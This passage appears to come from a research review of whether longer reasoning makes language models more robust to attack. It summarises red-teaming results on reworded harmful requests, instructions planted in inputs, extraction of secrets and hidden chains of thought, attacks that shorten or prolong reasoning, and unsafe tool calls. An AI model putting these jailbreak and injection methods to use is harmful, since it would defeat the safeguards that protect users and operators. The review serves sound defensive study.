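Extra reasoning made little difference when the attacking model could reword harmful requests. The attacker usually removed the obvious sign of bad intent and asked for general information on the same subject, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues blame the grading, which counted some replies as harmful although OpenAI's policies allowed them. That may be right, but real requests are often ambiguous too, and the experiment gives no evidence that reasoning helps with those.

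Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its rules, without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning effort, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but the testers still found 20 successful prompts at every level.

An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. One kind of prompt made o1-mini reason much less, which made other attacks more effective, although o1-preview was more resistant. Zaremba and colleagues warn that attackers could also trap a model in long, unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest level of effort, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. This correlation doesn't prove that length caused the failures, since a confusing input could both lengthen the reasoning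 and mislead the model.

### Replications on open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its limit, they made it answer at once, and when it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the instructions planted in its input with the longest reasoning limit, compared with about 35% with the shortest. It kept a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. As in OpenAI's maths tasks, the prompts stated the rule to follow. Longer reasoning again made almost no difference to how often models refused harmful requests.

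The effect reverses if the attacker can read the chain of thought. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever forbidden text appeared anywhere in it. By that measure, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 resisted planted instructions about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the probability that a chain of L tokens reveals it is at least

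1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Leaks of this kind matter most when they contain secrets or dangerous instructions, because an attacker can copy these directly from the reasoning. Wu and colleagues are less worried about planted instructions, because the attacker usually wants to change the final output. A chain of thought that repeats a planted instruction and then rejects it could also count as a failure.

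Many companies hide their models' reasoning, but people in a public contest extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that calls other programs while it reasons can also cause harm before it answers. In a simulation of this, a reasoning version of Phi-4 avoided unsafe calls every time when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but about 87% of the time when it reasoned for 8,000.

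Wu and colleagues used fairly simple attacks, so even the favourable results may overstate robustness. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before answering, yet adaptive attacks nearly always succeeded against it when it had no added defence.

Training a model to reason can make it easier to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by the compute an attacker needs to reach a given level of risk. Among the fine-tuned versions of Tulu3-8B, the one trained only to imitate example answers was the most robust. Further training on preferences or with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards made it less robust against all three attacks tested.

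### Combining reasoning with adversarial training

A rule about an image doesn't help a model much if the model can't recognise what the image shows. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) therefore predicted that extra compute at answer time would help most when attacked inputs resemble the training data, as they do after adversarial training. They point to OpenAI's results on 200 images that other researchers had perturbed to fool Google's Bard chatbot. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning.

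McDonald and colleagues gave the same images to three related models, each of which either answered at once or wrote a chain of thought first:

| Adversarial training | Clean, at once | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, at once | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

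On attacked images, only the two adversarially trained models gained enough from reasoning to pass the paper's strict significance test, but the difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points is only six images. The attack targeted other models and had no measurable effect on the model with heavy adversarial training, so that model's 11-point gain is probably the ordinary benefit of reasoning about a picture it can recognise.

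The difference was larger in a white-box test in which the attacker tried to make the model misname an object's shape, colour or texture. The prompt told the model to trust a written description over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64 out of 255, five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps the attack needed from 25 to 63 for the heavily trained model, but only from 6 to 7 for the one without adversarial training. With a limit of 16, repetition also helped the lightly trained model, raising the average from 19 steps to 27.

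Repeating a sentence in the prompt isn't reasoning, and 63 steps is not a large attack. In a further experiment that did use reasoning, McDonald and colleagues briefly trained the vision component of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model on adversarial examples. Reasoning for thousands of tokens per image made the model significantly more robust only after this training. For images, at least, longer reasoning seems to supplement adversarial training more than replace it.

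### Backtracking as a general strategy

Models that reason at length may also cope better with damage to their own chain of thought. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size that learned from long chains of thought. They made a change every 100 tokens while the models were writing:

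| Change | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 56% |
| Inserting "not" | 28% | 56% |
| Inserting "\*MEOW\*" | 28% | 44% |
| Deleting five characters | 24% | 48% |

The chat model lost 30% to 40% of its accuracy, and the reasoning model lost 0% to 21%. But the test had only 25 questions, and "\*MEOW\*" lowered both models' accuracy by the same 12 percentage points. Every accuracy is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that each model answered each question only once. If so, the standard errors would be about 10 percentage points rather than the published 4. The much larger tests by von Recum and colleagues are better evidence that reasoning models recover well.

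Zhao and colleagues attribute the recovery to backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step to check or redo it. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro examine DeepSeek R1's answers to ten questions, and the vast majority of the backtracking corrected no error. In one answer, R1 calculated the area of a triangle correctly, then recalculated it with another formula. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training teaches a general habit of caution. Recognising a wrong step is hard, so the model backtracks often instead of only when necessary.

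Checking its own solutions makes a model's answers longer. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens and is wrong 20% of the time, and a 500-token check corrects half of the errors. Checking every solution raises accuracy from 80% to 90% but makes every answer 50% longer. If the model could check only the wrong solutions, it would need just 100 extra tokens per answer on average.

Later training could also weaken the habit of backtracking. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human rater to choose between two correct solutions, only one of which backtracked. With standard rating instructions, it chose the direct solution 78% of the time on competition maths. On a mixed set of questions, it chose the direct solution 52% of the time and the backtracking one 41%. Training a model on such preferences would discourage backtracking even where it improves accuracy. For example, if direct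 solutions are right on eight out of ten questions and backtracking ones on all ten, a rater who prefers the shorter correct solution would still choose the direct one eight times.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A model may recover from a false step because it never needed the written steps. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that had reached the correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could silently bypass the false step, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. These are the percentages of continuations that followed it:

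| Model | Grade-school maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Without any changes, Gemma answered 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% of the questions in these three sets correctly, so it followed false steps more often on tasks it found harder. Within the general-knowledge test, it followed them 7.5% of the time for high-school psychology and 53.7% for global facts, the lowest and highest rates, although the question format and kinds of change were the same. On grade-school maths, Gemma bypassed the false step 94.5% of the time and openly corrected it only 1.6%.

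Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of change. But the kind of change mattered more on one set of hard arithmetic problems, where Gemma followed false numbers 64.5% of the time and misleading text 18.6% of the time. False numbers evidently do the most harm when the model has to calculate with them.

The labels are also uncertain. A language model sorted the successful continuations into bypasses and corrections, and changing its instructions moved the proportion of bypasses from 4.0% to 89.2%. Human annotators agreed closely on which continuations had followed the false step. In a random sample, they found that 24% had followed it on hard reasoning, compared with 44% under the paper's labels. They found 15% on general knowledge and none on grade-school maths, so the trend remains but is less steep. All three models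 are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

A test that corrupts the written steps therefore measures different things on easy and hard problems. If a model can solve a problem without the steps, a high recovery rate doesn't show that it can repair faulty reasoning. Many of the recovery tests, including GASP's main one, used problems that the model could already solve reliably, where it is most likely to bypass the steps. A more informative test would use problems that the model fails when it must answer immediately, and would separately report how often the model explicitly corrects the error.

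This doubt applies less to the experiments on reasoning length. There the attack stayed the same while the amount of reasoning changed, so the reasoning must have contributed to the result.

### Paying once or at every answer

Adversarial training adds compute once, during training, while longer reasoning adds it to every answer. By the usual approximations, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about two. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 million tokens and runs a 20-step attack before each update, which multiplies the training compute by about 21. The same compute would add 10,000 tokens of reasoning to about 630,000 answers. If both methods gave equal protection, longer reasoning would use less compute only if the model answered fewer questions than that.

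Developers can reserve longer reasoning for risky requests. It also tends to improve clean accuracy, which adversarial training often lowers. But users have to wait longer, and an attacker can raise the developer's computing costs by provoking unproductive reasoning.

None of these studies compares longer reasoning with adversarial training at equal total compute. Zaremba and colleagues vary the attacker's effort and the model's reasoning, but not adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues combine the two defences without matching the compute each uses. *Risk Under Pressure* counts the attacker's compute, which would be a useful measure of robustness in such a comparison. A fair comparison would also have to fix the number of answers, because the more answers the model gives, the less reasoning the same total compute allows for each.
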